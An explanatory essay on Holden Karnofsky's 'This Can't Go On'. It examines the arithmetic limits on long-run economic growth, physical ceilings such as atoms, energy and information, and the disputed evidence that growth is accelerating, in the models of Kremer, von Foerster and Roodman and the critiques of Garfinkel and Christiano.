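# Karnofsky's "This Can't Go On": the argument from economic growth to transformative AI

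## What the post argues and what it is meant to show

*This Can't Go On* (August 3, 2021) is a blog post by Holden Karnofsky about long-run economic growth. Karnofsky was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had recommended over $1 billion in grants, and had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. (By August 2025 he had moved to the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, according to the notes for *The most important century* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with him.) The post is part of a series on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He thinks the most likely reason is that advanced AI will set off an explosion in growth and scientific progress.

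The post is mainly about economic growth and has little to do with AI. Karnofsky argues that growth of a few percent a year, which nearly everyone alive regards as normal, is very recent by historical standards and cannot continue for even another 10,000 years. Something else must therefore replace it, and he thinks people should be less quick to dismiss the stranger possibilities.

### Growth, doubling and acceleration

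Economists usually use "growth" to mean real growth, the yearly percentage rise in the value of what an economy produces, after removing inflation. *What is Economic Growth?*, Karnofsky's short explainer on Cold Takes, gives the example of an island where ten people produce 10,000 servings of rice and 10,000 of beans in a year. At $10 a serving, their output is worth $200,000. The next year, twelve people produce 12,000 servings of each and the price rises to $15, so output is worth $360,000. That is an 80% increase in dollars, but prices have risen 50%, so real growth is 20% (1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2). Output per person hasn't changed, because the population also grew by 20%. Growth in this sense can come from more people, more output per person, or both.

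Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world. It leaves out whatever people do not pay for, such as free entertainment or the work that family members do for each other. Philip Trammell, who writes on economics and AI, observes that economists and AI forecasters often talk as if real output measured prosperity. That habit does little harm over a decade, but an argument that covers thousands of years depends much more on the measure.

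Karnofsky uses frontier growth, meaning growth in the richest economies, which cannot grow by copying richer ones. He assumes a rate of 2% a year, after checking American figures, which were 2.5% for 2000–2020 and 2.05% for 2015–2020. World growth is higher because countries such as China have been catching up. A higher rate would reach any limit sooner, so 2% is a conservative choice for his argument.

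An economy growing at a constant 2% a year doubles every 35 years, so one of size 1 reaches 2 after 35 years, 4 after 70 and 8 after 105. This is exponential growth. In superexponential (or hyperbolic) growth, the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. If the rate starts at 2% and doubles whenever the economy does, the first doubling takes 35 years, the next 17.5 and the third 8.75, so the economy reaches 8 after about 61 years. If the doublings continued this way, their times would add up to 70 years, and output would become infinite in year 70. No real economy can do this, so the pattern has to break before then. The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart for the first few decades, which is why it matters so much where a chart begins.

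### The steps of the post

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, goes through roughly four steps.

1. He puts two charts of the world economy side by side. One starts in 1950, and on a logarithmic scale (where constant growth makes a straight line) it is a straight line. The other starts in 5000 BC, and its line gets steeper and steeper until it is close to vertical. Both use the same historical data. Karnofsky calls the outlook that goes with the short chart "Business As Usual".
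2. From the long chart he concludes that growth is now near its historical high. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted a couple of hundred years, out of thousands of years of civilization.
3. He argues that this rate has a ceiling. At 2% a year the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.
4. So the present rate has to give way to something else, and he offers three candidates. In stagnation, growth slows and more or less stops. In explosion it accelerates until the economy doubles every year, or even every week or hour. In collapse, a catastrophe destroys so much that civilization never gets back to today's rate, or humanity dies out.

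Karnofsky infers from steps 2 and 3 that this will probably be at least one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If growth like today's can last at most another 82 centuries or so, then no more than about 82 future centuries can grow as fast as this one, unless centuries of decline in between allow more. An explosion in growth could make this century the fastest of all, and a bad enough catastrophe could make it the last.

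The ceiling shows that steady growth must end, which is compatible with a slow fade. Only the long chart supports an explosion. Karnofsky asks what would happen if the past acceleration resumed, and points to a projection by his colleague David Roodman in which output becomes infinite this century. An exploding economy would also reach the ceiling much sooner. By Karnofsky's arithmetic, output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years, and then growth would have to slow.

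One reader complained that the forecast amounts to saying the economy will get much bigger, get much smaller, stay about the same or do something else. That covers nearly every possibility, so the reader saw little in it that could count as evidence. This is a fair criticism of the list, and Karnofsky does add that maybe something else will happen. But the argument excludes the future most people assume, in which the economy grows by a few percent a year indefinitely. That is a real prediction, though a weak one, because it rules out such growth only after thousands of years.

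Rob Wiblin raised a version of the same point when he interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that gets much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. He asked whether growth could just continue at an ever slower rate, leaving a world that is still recognizable in 500 years. Karnofsky replied that people alive today would then be living at the tail end of the fastest growth there will ever be, in a history that might run to billions of years. That is true, but it describes how the present would look to someone far in the future, and Wiblin had asked about what is coming. A century can have some of the fastest growth in history without any upheaval for the people who live through it.

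### The parallel claim about science

Karnofsky thinks that if scientific and technological progress could be charted, the chart would look much like the one for the economy. He uses Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which lists inventions and discoveries from 4 million BC onward, as a stand-in. Of its 654 pages, 553 cover the years after 1500. He also mentions a dataset of historical figures, starting in 800 BC, that has over ten times as many science entries after 1500 as before. He concedes that reference works may favor the recent past, but believes the overall impression is right. On this view, science could also stagnate, collapse or explode, and it would explode if some technology greatly increased the number of minds working on it.

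Some readers replied that calendar years are the wrong unit, because discoveries need people to make them and far more people have been alive recently. One estimated that over 20% of all humans ever born were born after 1650, and expected the share to be higher among literate people with time to think. Another estimated, very roughly, that most of the total years of human life have been lived since about 1300.

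Per calendar year, Asimov's book has roughly 40,000 times as many pages for the period after 1500 as for the period before. If half of all human life-years fall after 1500, which is a little generous to the readers' side, the ratio per life-year is 553 pages to 101, or about five and a half. Some concentration remains to be explained, but population accounts for nearly all of the apparent strangeness. The readers' point therefore weakens Asimov's page count as independent evidence that the present is extremely unusual. It does little harm to Karnofsky's larger argument, though. If the number of minds accounts for most of the speed of discovery, a technology that multiplied minds should speed it up.

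### What the argument is for

In the Cold Takes roadmap to the "Most important century" series, *This Can't Go On* comes after three posts on humanity's long-run future and just before the posts on AI. Its purpose becomes clearer a few posts later, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where Karnofsky asks how strong the evidence must be before anyone should believe that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, will arrive this century. He calls this the burden of proof.

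Karnofsky wants to address the reaction "That's too wild." He suggests that it usually rests on a simple way of looking at things that makes the claim very unlikely from the start. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google may have good arguments, but there are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any become Google. The arguments have to overcome the low starting probability set by that base rate.

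The claim that this is the most important century starts from a very low base rate. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on what counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, any given century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is under 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replies that humanity could plausibly launch a galaxy-wide civilization within the next 1,000 centuries, which raises the chance for each of them to about 1 in 1,000. By his own account, this still leaves him short by a factor of about 100. He addresses that gap with points from *This Can't Go On*. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, growth can continue at its current rate for at most 80 or so more centuries, and science may have advanced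 more in five centuries than in all the time before.

He does not say how much of the factor of 100 these facts make up. As an illustration, if the decisive century has to be one of the 82 in which growth like today's is possible, the 1 in 1,000 chance becomes about 1 in 82. That supplies a factor of about 12 and leaves a factor of about 8 for the evidence on AI itself. For someone who doubts that assumption, the post supplies much less of the factor of 100.

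Karnofsky also uses the post to answer a second form of the "too wild" reaction, which is that the world doesn't change that fast. Growth has been steady for 200 years, and in the richest countries it has if anything been slowing. He calls this a reasonable perspective and says it makes him especially skeptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier. He again answers with the long chart, on which acceleration is the usual pattern and the last two centuries might be a "blip". But he says he offers the growth projection as a perspective on the burden of proof, not as a mainline forecast. His dates for transformative AI rest mainly on a separate method that estimates how much computation such an AI would need.

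Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that for years, when people urged him to work on AI, he felt they had a "burden of argumentation" to meet. He was funding bed nets, which randomized trials had shown to work, and they were asking him to prioritize something they said would be the most important event in history and would happen in his lifetime, which seemed suspiciously convenient. *This Can't Go On* is best read as part of what changed his mind about how heavy that burden should be.

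### "Call me in a few thousand years"

The most common reaction to the post seems to have been indifference to whether growth can last another 10,000 years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky gives two reasons to care. The first is that far more people will probably live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so anything that might affect them matters a great deal, and he is not convinced that we can't affect them today. The second is that he finds it useful to imagine an observer billions of years old, for whom 200 years of rapid growth has barely started. He thinks people who take that point of view will be less inclined to assume that things will stay as they have been for generations.

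Both are decent reasons to think about the far future, but neither implies that the current growth rate will end sooner, and the shrug was about timing. The figures that follow are illustrations, not Karnofsky's estimates. At 2% a year, the economy of 2100 will be about 4.3 times as large as that of 2026, while the ceiling is at a factor of around 10⁷⁰. The ceiling argument therefore doesn't require growth to change this century. If the present regime is equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in this one is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%.

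A rule proposed by Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, gives a much larger number. It predicts how long something will last from its age alone. The rule assumes that an observer has no reason to think they are at a special moment, and so is equally likely to be anywhere in the thing's total lifespan. The chance of its lasting at least *Y* times its present age again is then 1/(1 + *Y*). Rapid growth is about 200 years old, and 2100 is 74 years away, so *Y* is 0.37. This gives rapid growth a 73% chance of surviving to 2100 and a 27% chance of ending before then.

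The 1.2% and 27% figures rest on different prior assumptions, neither of which comes from evidence about economies. The 1.2% comes from treating every century up to the ceiling as equally likely to be the last, and the 27% from assuming that the chance of lasting to a given age is inversely proportional to that age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed. He points out that once the age is known, the "no special moment" idea adds nothing to the prediction, which depends entirely on what one believed beforehand about how long such things last, after ruling out every duration shorter than the age already reached.

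Caves would allow Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale, and economic growth has at least one, Karnofsky's ceiling. The rule doesn't take the ceiling into account and gives the present regime a 2.4% chance of outlasting it, which is a small error. Growth may also have other time scales, set by population or by how fast new ideas get harder to find, and these could change the answer much more, in either direction. So 27% is a reasonable figure for someone who knows only the age of the regime. It does show that "thousands of years away" is too reassuring a reading of the post, since the ceiling is the latest date at which the present rate could end, and the rate could easily end sooner.

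But "end" here covers a slide to zero growth, a nuclear war and an economy that doubles every year. Someone who accepts the whole 27% still has to divide it among these three outcomes, and the age of the regime doesn't help them do so.

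## Whether physics limits the size of the economy

Karnofsky's claim that growth of 2% a year cannot last another 10,000 years rests on comparing the size of the economy with the number of atoms in the galaxy. The arithmetic is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is much less clear that the size of an economy has anything to do with the number of atoms.

### Counting atoms

At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, over 8,200 years. Karnofsky compares this with a deliberately high count of the atoms in the Milky Way. He takes the highest estimate of the galaxy's mass that Wikipedia lists, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the Sun (9 × 10⁴² kg), and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg). Hydrogen is the lightest atom, so this gives the highest possible count for that mass, about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹. Each atom would have to support about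 six economies the size of today's.

The true number of atoms is smaller, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter. *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) uses a mass of 3 × 10⁴² kg, of which 6.5% is ordinary matter, which gives about 1.2 × 10⁶⁸ atoms. Most of those atoms are also out of reach within 8,200 years, because nobody can travel more than 8,200 light-years in that time and Karnofsky takes the galaxy's radius to be 129,000 light-years.

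Raising or lowering the ceiling doesn't change the date much. At 2% a year the economy grows tenfold every 116 years, so it would reach a ceiling ten times higher only 116 years later, and one a thousand times lower about 350 years sooner. The growth rate matters far more. At 1% a year, the economy would take about 16,300 years to reach the same size, about twice as long as at 2%.

The argument comes from *Limits to growth* (2009), a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every 15 years, or grows by about 4.7% a year. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reproduces his figures. Ten thousand years at that rate would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰. With ten billion people today and 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living,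 one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times better, or some mix of the two. After only 3,000 years, each atom would have to support one person at today's standard.

### Counting energy

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, gets an earlier limit from energy use. American energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. In his blog post *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy uses 2.3% for convenience, because it means a tenfold increase each century. At that rate, energy use would match all the sunlight striking the Earth in a little over 400 years, the Sun's total output in about 1,400, and the output of the galaxy's 100 billion stars in about 2,500. Karnofsky cites the last figure but says he doesn't know whether the average star gives off as much energy as the Sun. If it gives off a tenth as much, energy use would reach the galaxy's output a century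 earlier.

Heat becomes a problem long before then. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as waste heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. By Murphy's calculations, the surface would be hot enough to boil water in about 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

These are limits on energy use, but economic output can grow faster than energy use. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, estimates that world energy use grows by roughly 2% a year while the energy needed per dollar of output falls by about 1%, which together give economic growth of about 3%. He doubts that the energy needed per dollar can keep falling for long. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

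Murphy then supposes that output keeps growing after physical resource use stops growing. If physical goods make up half of the economy at the start and output grows by 2.3% a year, they make up 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would become almost free. He finds this absurd for things in fixed supply that nobody can do without, since one person could buy them all and then raise the price. He therefore expects their share of the economy to hit a floor, after which the rest of the economy can't grow either. If the floor is 25%, as in his illustration, an economy in which physical goods start at 50% can double only once, which takes about 30 years.

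An economist who had trained in physics wrote a scathing reply to the dinner post, in which Murphy had already made the point about buying everything up. Air is also essential and in fixed supply, the critic observed, and it is free. Anyone who tried to buy all of it would drive up the price until they had to stop, and would probably then sell at a loss. The critic also seized on Murphy's epilogue, which grants that life could keep improving while energy use stays flat. Murphy prefers to call this "development", but it is what economists mean by growth. (Murphy does add that he doubts it could continue at 2% a year.)

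The air example is weaker than it looks, because air is free only while there is far more of it than anyone wants, and in Murphy's scenario people use all the available energy. But his story about one buyer cornering the market is no better. Without it, his argument depends on richer people continuing to compete for the same energy hard enough to keep its price up. Perhaps they will, especially if their new pleasures run on computers, but that is a guess about economic behavior that the laws of thermodynamics don't settle.

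### Value without matter

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, raised the main objection on Econlib (2009). He asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever in simulations once virtual reality works. "Economics is about value, not matter", he wrote, and if people accept virtual goods in place of real ones, a shortage of atoms needn't stop them from having whatever they want. Some readers answered that simulations need computers, which need matter and energy. Even a civilization expanding at the speed of light gains matter only in proportion to *t*³, where *t* is the time since it began expanding. Its growth rate is therefore 3/*t*, which falls below 2% a year after 150 years.

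*Limits to growth* appears to have been Hanson's reply to Caplan. He asks how good a life would have to be to count as 10¹⁴⁰ times better than subsistence. He imagines someone at subsistence level who is risk-averse, so that quadrupling their income only doubles its worth to them. By his calculation, this person would give up a guaranteed twentyfold raise for a chance to roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the better life only if they all came up 1. He doesn't believe virtual reality could be that good. In a later passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he says that such growth seems impossible at least for minds with "human-like psychologies". This sensible qualification makes the limit partly psychological.

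A reader of Karnofsky's post gave a more everyday example than virtual reality. An email serves the same purpose as a letter but arrives at once, is easier to search and uses far less matter, so value rose while the use of atoms fell. Another reader mocked the idea of dividing economies by atoms, pointing out that Jeff Bezos has 78 organs and a fortune of $200 billion, but that the resulting $2.6 billion or so per organ doesn't measure how much an organ can sustain. Both readers are right that value depends on how matter is arranged. But email shows only that value per atom can rise, and for the objection to succeed, it would have to rise by a factor of around 10⁷⁰ and then keep rising.

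The philosopher Toby Ord explained in 2009 why that is hard to rule out. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has finitely many distinguishable states, which would put some maximum on its value. But the conjecture could be false, and some arrangements of matter might have infinite value. Even if there is a maximum, nobody knows how high it is or how fast it rises with the size of the region. A later reader expanded on this last point, suggesting that a digital mind that uses a million times as much computation as a human brain might have far more than a million times the welfare.

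Others have accepted that there is a physical limit but disputed whether to count it in atoms. *staving off cosmic malthus* (2009), a blog post replying to Hanson, proposes storing information in photons, each of which might hold 10³⁰ bits. If future technology could turn the Sun's protons and neutrons into light, the photons would hold about 10⁹⁷ bits. This is very speculative, since nobody has ever seen a proton decay. The Sun has roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, so the gain over storing one bit per atom is a factor of 10⁴⁰, enough for about 4,650 more years of 2% growth. According to the post, even photons would only delay the limit.

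### The $10⁸⁵ experience

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky considers the argument that value can grow without more matter, and tries to imagine how that could happen. Suppose someone discovers an experience that the market values at $10⁸⁵. World output is a little under $10¹⁴ a year, so one person having this experience would make the economy about 10⁷¹ times as large as it is now. This would use only the 10²⁸ atoms in a human body, and nobody would have to physically fit an economy into an atom.

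Karnofsky then points out that someone who valued an experience that much would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it, if they were neutral about risk and valued their own life at no more than a year of world output. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they all died without having the experience. He admits that risk neutrality is an "iffy" assumption, and that a real person might pay an enormous price for the experience without wanting to bet their life on it.

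In his other thought experiment, he supposes, implausibly, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is that good, then turns every atom in the galaxy into a person having a perfect year. He puts the result at 3 × 10⁷⁸ times today's economy, a size it would reach in 9,150 years at 2% annual growth. He mistakenly counts 3 × 10⁸ seconds in a year, when there are about 3 × 10⁷. Correcting this shortens the time by about a century, to roughly 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, every atom would need to be a person whose year was about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

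Karnofsky concludes that an economy this valuable would need beings very different from humans. He thinks the natural way to get there would be to discover what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce them, and that anyone who knew this would quickly rearrange the galaxy and soon come close to the limit. Growth of exactly 2% every year for thousands of years seems an odd way to get there. This is his best reply to Caplan, because it allows for astronomical value while still having the present growth rate end. It is also a hunch about how discovery works. He grants that the post "was never meant to be a mathematical proof" and that 2% growth for 10,000 years is possible in theory, but he wants a reason to expect it beyond the recent trend.

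### Bits or states

An example in the comments on Karnofsky's post shows the difference between the two sides more clearly. It uses the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* (including the energy equivalent of its mass), the bound in bits is 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2), where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For the Milky Way, one reader got about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. Sandberg and Manheim give 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶, apparently because they leave out the ln 2, but the difference amounts to only 24 years of growth.

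If value is proportional to the number of bits, and today's economy uses a single bit, growth of 2% a year would fill the galaxy's entire storage capacity in about 12,400 years. The single-bit assumption greatly overstates the room left for growth, yet even with it, the maximum storage that known physics allows adds only about 4,200 years to Karnofsky's figure.

But *n* bits can be in 2ⁿ states. If the value of the best state relative to an ordinary one could grow in proportion to the number of states, the ceiling would be 2 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁰⁶. Growth of 2% a year could then continue for around 10¹⁰⁸ years, so the ceiling would have no practical effect.

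Value proportional to bits is the more believable assumption. As one reader pointed out, a computer with ten times the memory can open about ten times as many browser tabs, even though the number of states it could be in grows by a factor with billions of digits. More possible states mean more options, but the number of options doesn't determine how good the best one is. Extra information also tends to be worth less as it accumulates, which another reader illustrated by comparing the works of Aristotle with one more YouTube video.

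Another reader tried to cap how much anything could be worth, based on the risks people will take. Most people would rather face a one-in-a-million risk of death than pay $1,000, which puts a life at no more than $10⁹ and ten billion lives at no more than $10¹⁹. If a typical person would not accept everyone's near-certain death for a one-in-a-million chance at anything, however good, then nothing is worth more than $10²⁵. Karnofsky's $10⁸⁵ experience exceeds that cap by a factor of 10⁶⁰. The reader's opponent saw that the weak point is the $1,000 figure. Richer people would pay more to avoid the same risk, so the cap rises with the wealth it is supposed to limit.

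### Is value finite?

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and David Manheim make the most systematic case for a limit. They agree with Karnofsky about economic growth in the ordinary sense. At 2% a year, the economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years, about the time needed to settle the galaxy. They imagine immediately turning the galaxy's whole mass into about 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year. As a return over 100,000 years on everything humanity could invest today, that would be only about 0.3% a year.

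They also argue that value of any kind is finite. They define value through choice, so the outcome a person picks has the higher value for that person. A finite region has finitely many states, so a ranking of them from worst to best has finitely many steps. To choose between gambles, people must also weigh how much better one outcome is than another, and someone might insist that one is infinitely better. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent even this preference. The galaxy has enough mass for about 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries, so a person who would take one banana over any number of blueberries makes the same choices as someone who values a banana slightly more than 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries.

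That leaves the possibility of enormous values attached to tiny probabilities. Here they argue that a person making decisions should ignore any outcome so unlikely that no evidence the universe could contain would convince that person it had happened.

A reader in the discussion thread *the upper limit of value* put more than 0.1% on physics being wrong in a way that permits infinities, and objected that this is enough to make expected value infinite again. Sandberg and Manheim concede that they can't refute this. The objection is a serious problem for some ethical theories but a minor one for a growth forecast, which can include endless growth as a 0.1% possibility.

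A bigger problem for Karnofsky is that a finite limit can be extremely high. Sandberg and Manheim use the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, about *e* to the power of 10¹²³, to limit how strong evidence can be. If value had a ceiling that high, growth of 2% a year wouldn't reach it for about 5 × 10¹²⁴ years. So the proof that value is finite doesn't show that growth must end within 10,000 years, or even 100,000. To show that, Sandberg and Manheim assume a limit on how much value one person can produce. Their figure of 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year is extremely generous, but it isn't derived from physics.

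### What real growth means over thousands of years

All of these calculations depend on "10⁷⁰ times as large as today's economy" having a meaning. To remove inflation, economists value the output of two years at the same prices. This works best when people buy much the same things in both years. One reader imagined two goods that take turns being fashionable. Whichever is in fashion costs twice as much as the other, and producers make only that one. Suppose they make 100 units every year. When the fashion changes, measured output doubles at the new prices ($100 to $200) and halves at the old prices ($200 to $100). The reader feared that measured GDP might double with every change of fashion, forever, while nothing improved. American statisticians avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, which here gives no growth. This is reasonable for adjacent years, when the two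 ratios are usually close.

A growth factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰ is the product of 8,200 such comparisons. If each one overstated growth by half a percentage point, the total would be too high by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The total also can't be checked by comparing the first and last economies directly, because they might have no goods in common. Food, for instance, would be worthless to simulated people. One reader suggested measuring growth by computing power, since people in any such economy would want more of it. Physics would then limit growth directly, but "growth" would mean growth in computing.

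Karnofsky deals with this by stipulating that 2% growth means "2% really real growth", so that whatever is valuable about the world's output, there is 2% more of it each year. This gives the ceiling argument a clear meaning, but nobody measures growth in that sense, and his 2% comes from ordinary GDP statistics. If what people really value has been growing at only 1% a year, the same ceiling is 16,300 years away. The problem also applies to past growth, and so to the long chart behind the case for an explosion, because hardly anything that people buy today existed in 5000 BC.

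## Whether economic history points to faster growth

The ceiling on growth only rules out many more millennia of steady growth. The argument that faster growth could replace steady growth, perhaps this century, rests on the long-run chart of the world economy and a theory of why growth sped up.

### People, ideas and output

The theory describes a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas (a hardier strain of wheat, say) raise output, and the extra output supports more people. Ideas matter so much here because many people can use the same one at once, which they can't do with a field. A farmer who copies a method of crop rotation doesn't stop its inventor from using it.

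The economist Michael Kremer built a model of the loop in 1993 and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. He usually assumed that people lived near subsistence, so that any gain in output produced more people and not richer ones. Suppose a million people discover enough each year to raise output by 0.1%. Two million people will discover twice as much and raise it by 0.2%, so the population will also grow twice as fast. The general form of the equation is

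growth rate = *s* · *y*ᴮ

where *y* is population or GWP, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever *y* does, and Kremer's estimates were close to that, at 1.03 and 1.22. For any *B* above 0, growth is superexponential and *y* reaches infinity on a definite date.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published such a date in 1960. They fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) writes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. On this curve, population doubles whenever the time left halves. That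 meant a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

The date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The curve was fairly accurate until about 1993 and then overshot. Starting from 3 billion people in 1960, it would have reached about 12 billion by 2010, when the true figure was about 7 billion. Von Foerster didn't believe in the doomsday himself. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population within bounds. There is reason for caution about the curve's successors, because it fitted two thousand years of data and made good predictions for three decades before it failed.

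### A curve through 12,000 years

The most careful successor is by David Roodman, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses gross world product instead of population. Its preferred series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman adds random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything after it. When he ran the model 20 times from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one run and still hadn't exploded by 5000 CE in others.

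His best estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When his model starts from GWP in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. To check whether errors in the ancient figures could explain these results, he raised them all, and then lowered them all, by as much as a factor of 2.7 for the earliest dates. The median year moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it is a weak check on errors that differ from one date to the next.

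In a plain-language companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman uses simple arithmetic to show where the acceleration comes from. His example economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36.

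Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology and labor grow at constant rates set by something outside the model. Roodman therefore finds acceleration easier to explain than the steady 1.7% annual growth in American output per person since 1820. He thinks the infinity shows that the model no longer applies, and that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. The instability could also end in a crash. When his model includes natural resources that economic activity uses up, output takes off and then falls to zero.

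Roodman also acknowledges that the model fits the last two centuries poorly. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, GWP was higher than in over 90% of the paths he simulated from earlier data. Since 1990 it has been well below what the model predicts.

The recent shortfall is large. Without the random shocks, the equation gives a simple formula for the time left before output becomes infinite:

time left = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

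With *B* at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, this is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. For an explosion in 2047, 28 years after the last data point, growth in 2019 would have had to be 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, more than twice the actual rate. The model overestimates growth because it calculates the rate from the size of the economy alone, without using recent growth rates.

One of Roodman's colleagues tried correcting for this. The original model's median date for explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, is 2043. Making the model start from 3.5% growth in 2020, about the recent world average, delays that date to around 2075. Starting from 2%, the frontier rate, delays it to about 2110. Recent growth might be unusually slow, so neither correction is obviously right, but 2047 looks far too early as a reading of the trend.

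### Why growth stopped accelerating

The loop weakened because extra output stopped producing extra people. This began around 1880 in rich countries and showed in world figures by the 1960s. Richer people have fewer children. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, and population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. Societies spent their new wealth on machines and schooling rather than on more children. A tractor can replace the labor of many farmhands, but not the better farming methods they might occasionally think of.

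Growth didn't collapse, partly because a rising share of people went into research. In semi-endogenous growth models, each improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so the number of researchers must grow steadily for technology to grow at a steady rate. These models can account for the acceleration of the past, when more output meant more people, and for the steadier growth since. They predict that growth will gradually slow if population levels off.

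That makes them a better guide to the next few decades than Roodman's curve. He replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that this one may be a pause lasting a century or so. Perhaps it is, but this slowdown has a known cause that shows no sign of going away on its own. To end it, something would have to start turning output into researchers again, and AI is the obvious candidate. Roodman's curve can't predict when that will happen, because it assumes that the loop never stopped working. At most it gives a rough idea of how fast growth could accelerate if the loop restarted.

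### One long acceleration or a single jump

It is also unclear whether the loop explains the distant past. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence of steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Most of the ancient data are guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well.

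Roodman objected that much of the critique targeted *B* = 1, when the question is whether *B* is greater than 0. Even at 0.55, output eventually becomes infinite. Garfinkel accepted this. But when he fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700, his range for *B* was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value and only narrowly excludes Roodman's, but it includes 0, which would mean no acceleration. He gives the result little weight because the figures are so poor. Roodman is right about which question matters, but the data from before 1700 are not enough to answer it.

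Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, showed that the evidence for accelerating growth depends heavily on one number, the estimate of population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it 13,000-fold. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable. Christiano agreed that the estimate could easily be that far off.

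Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration because it is simpler. The rival model of three eras, each with a constant growth rate, has more parameters to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits badly after 1500, when growth sped up gradually. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a clean switch between rates, and that American crops such as potatoes and corn gave the Old World a one-off boost. Christiano's point about parameters is good, but it is weaker after 1960, because a single curve needs an extra assumption to explain the slowdown and so becomes less simple.

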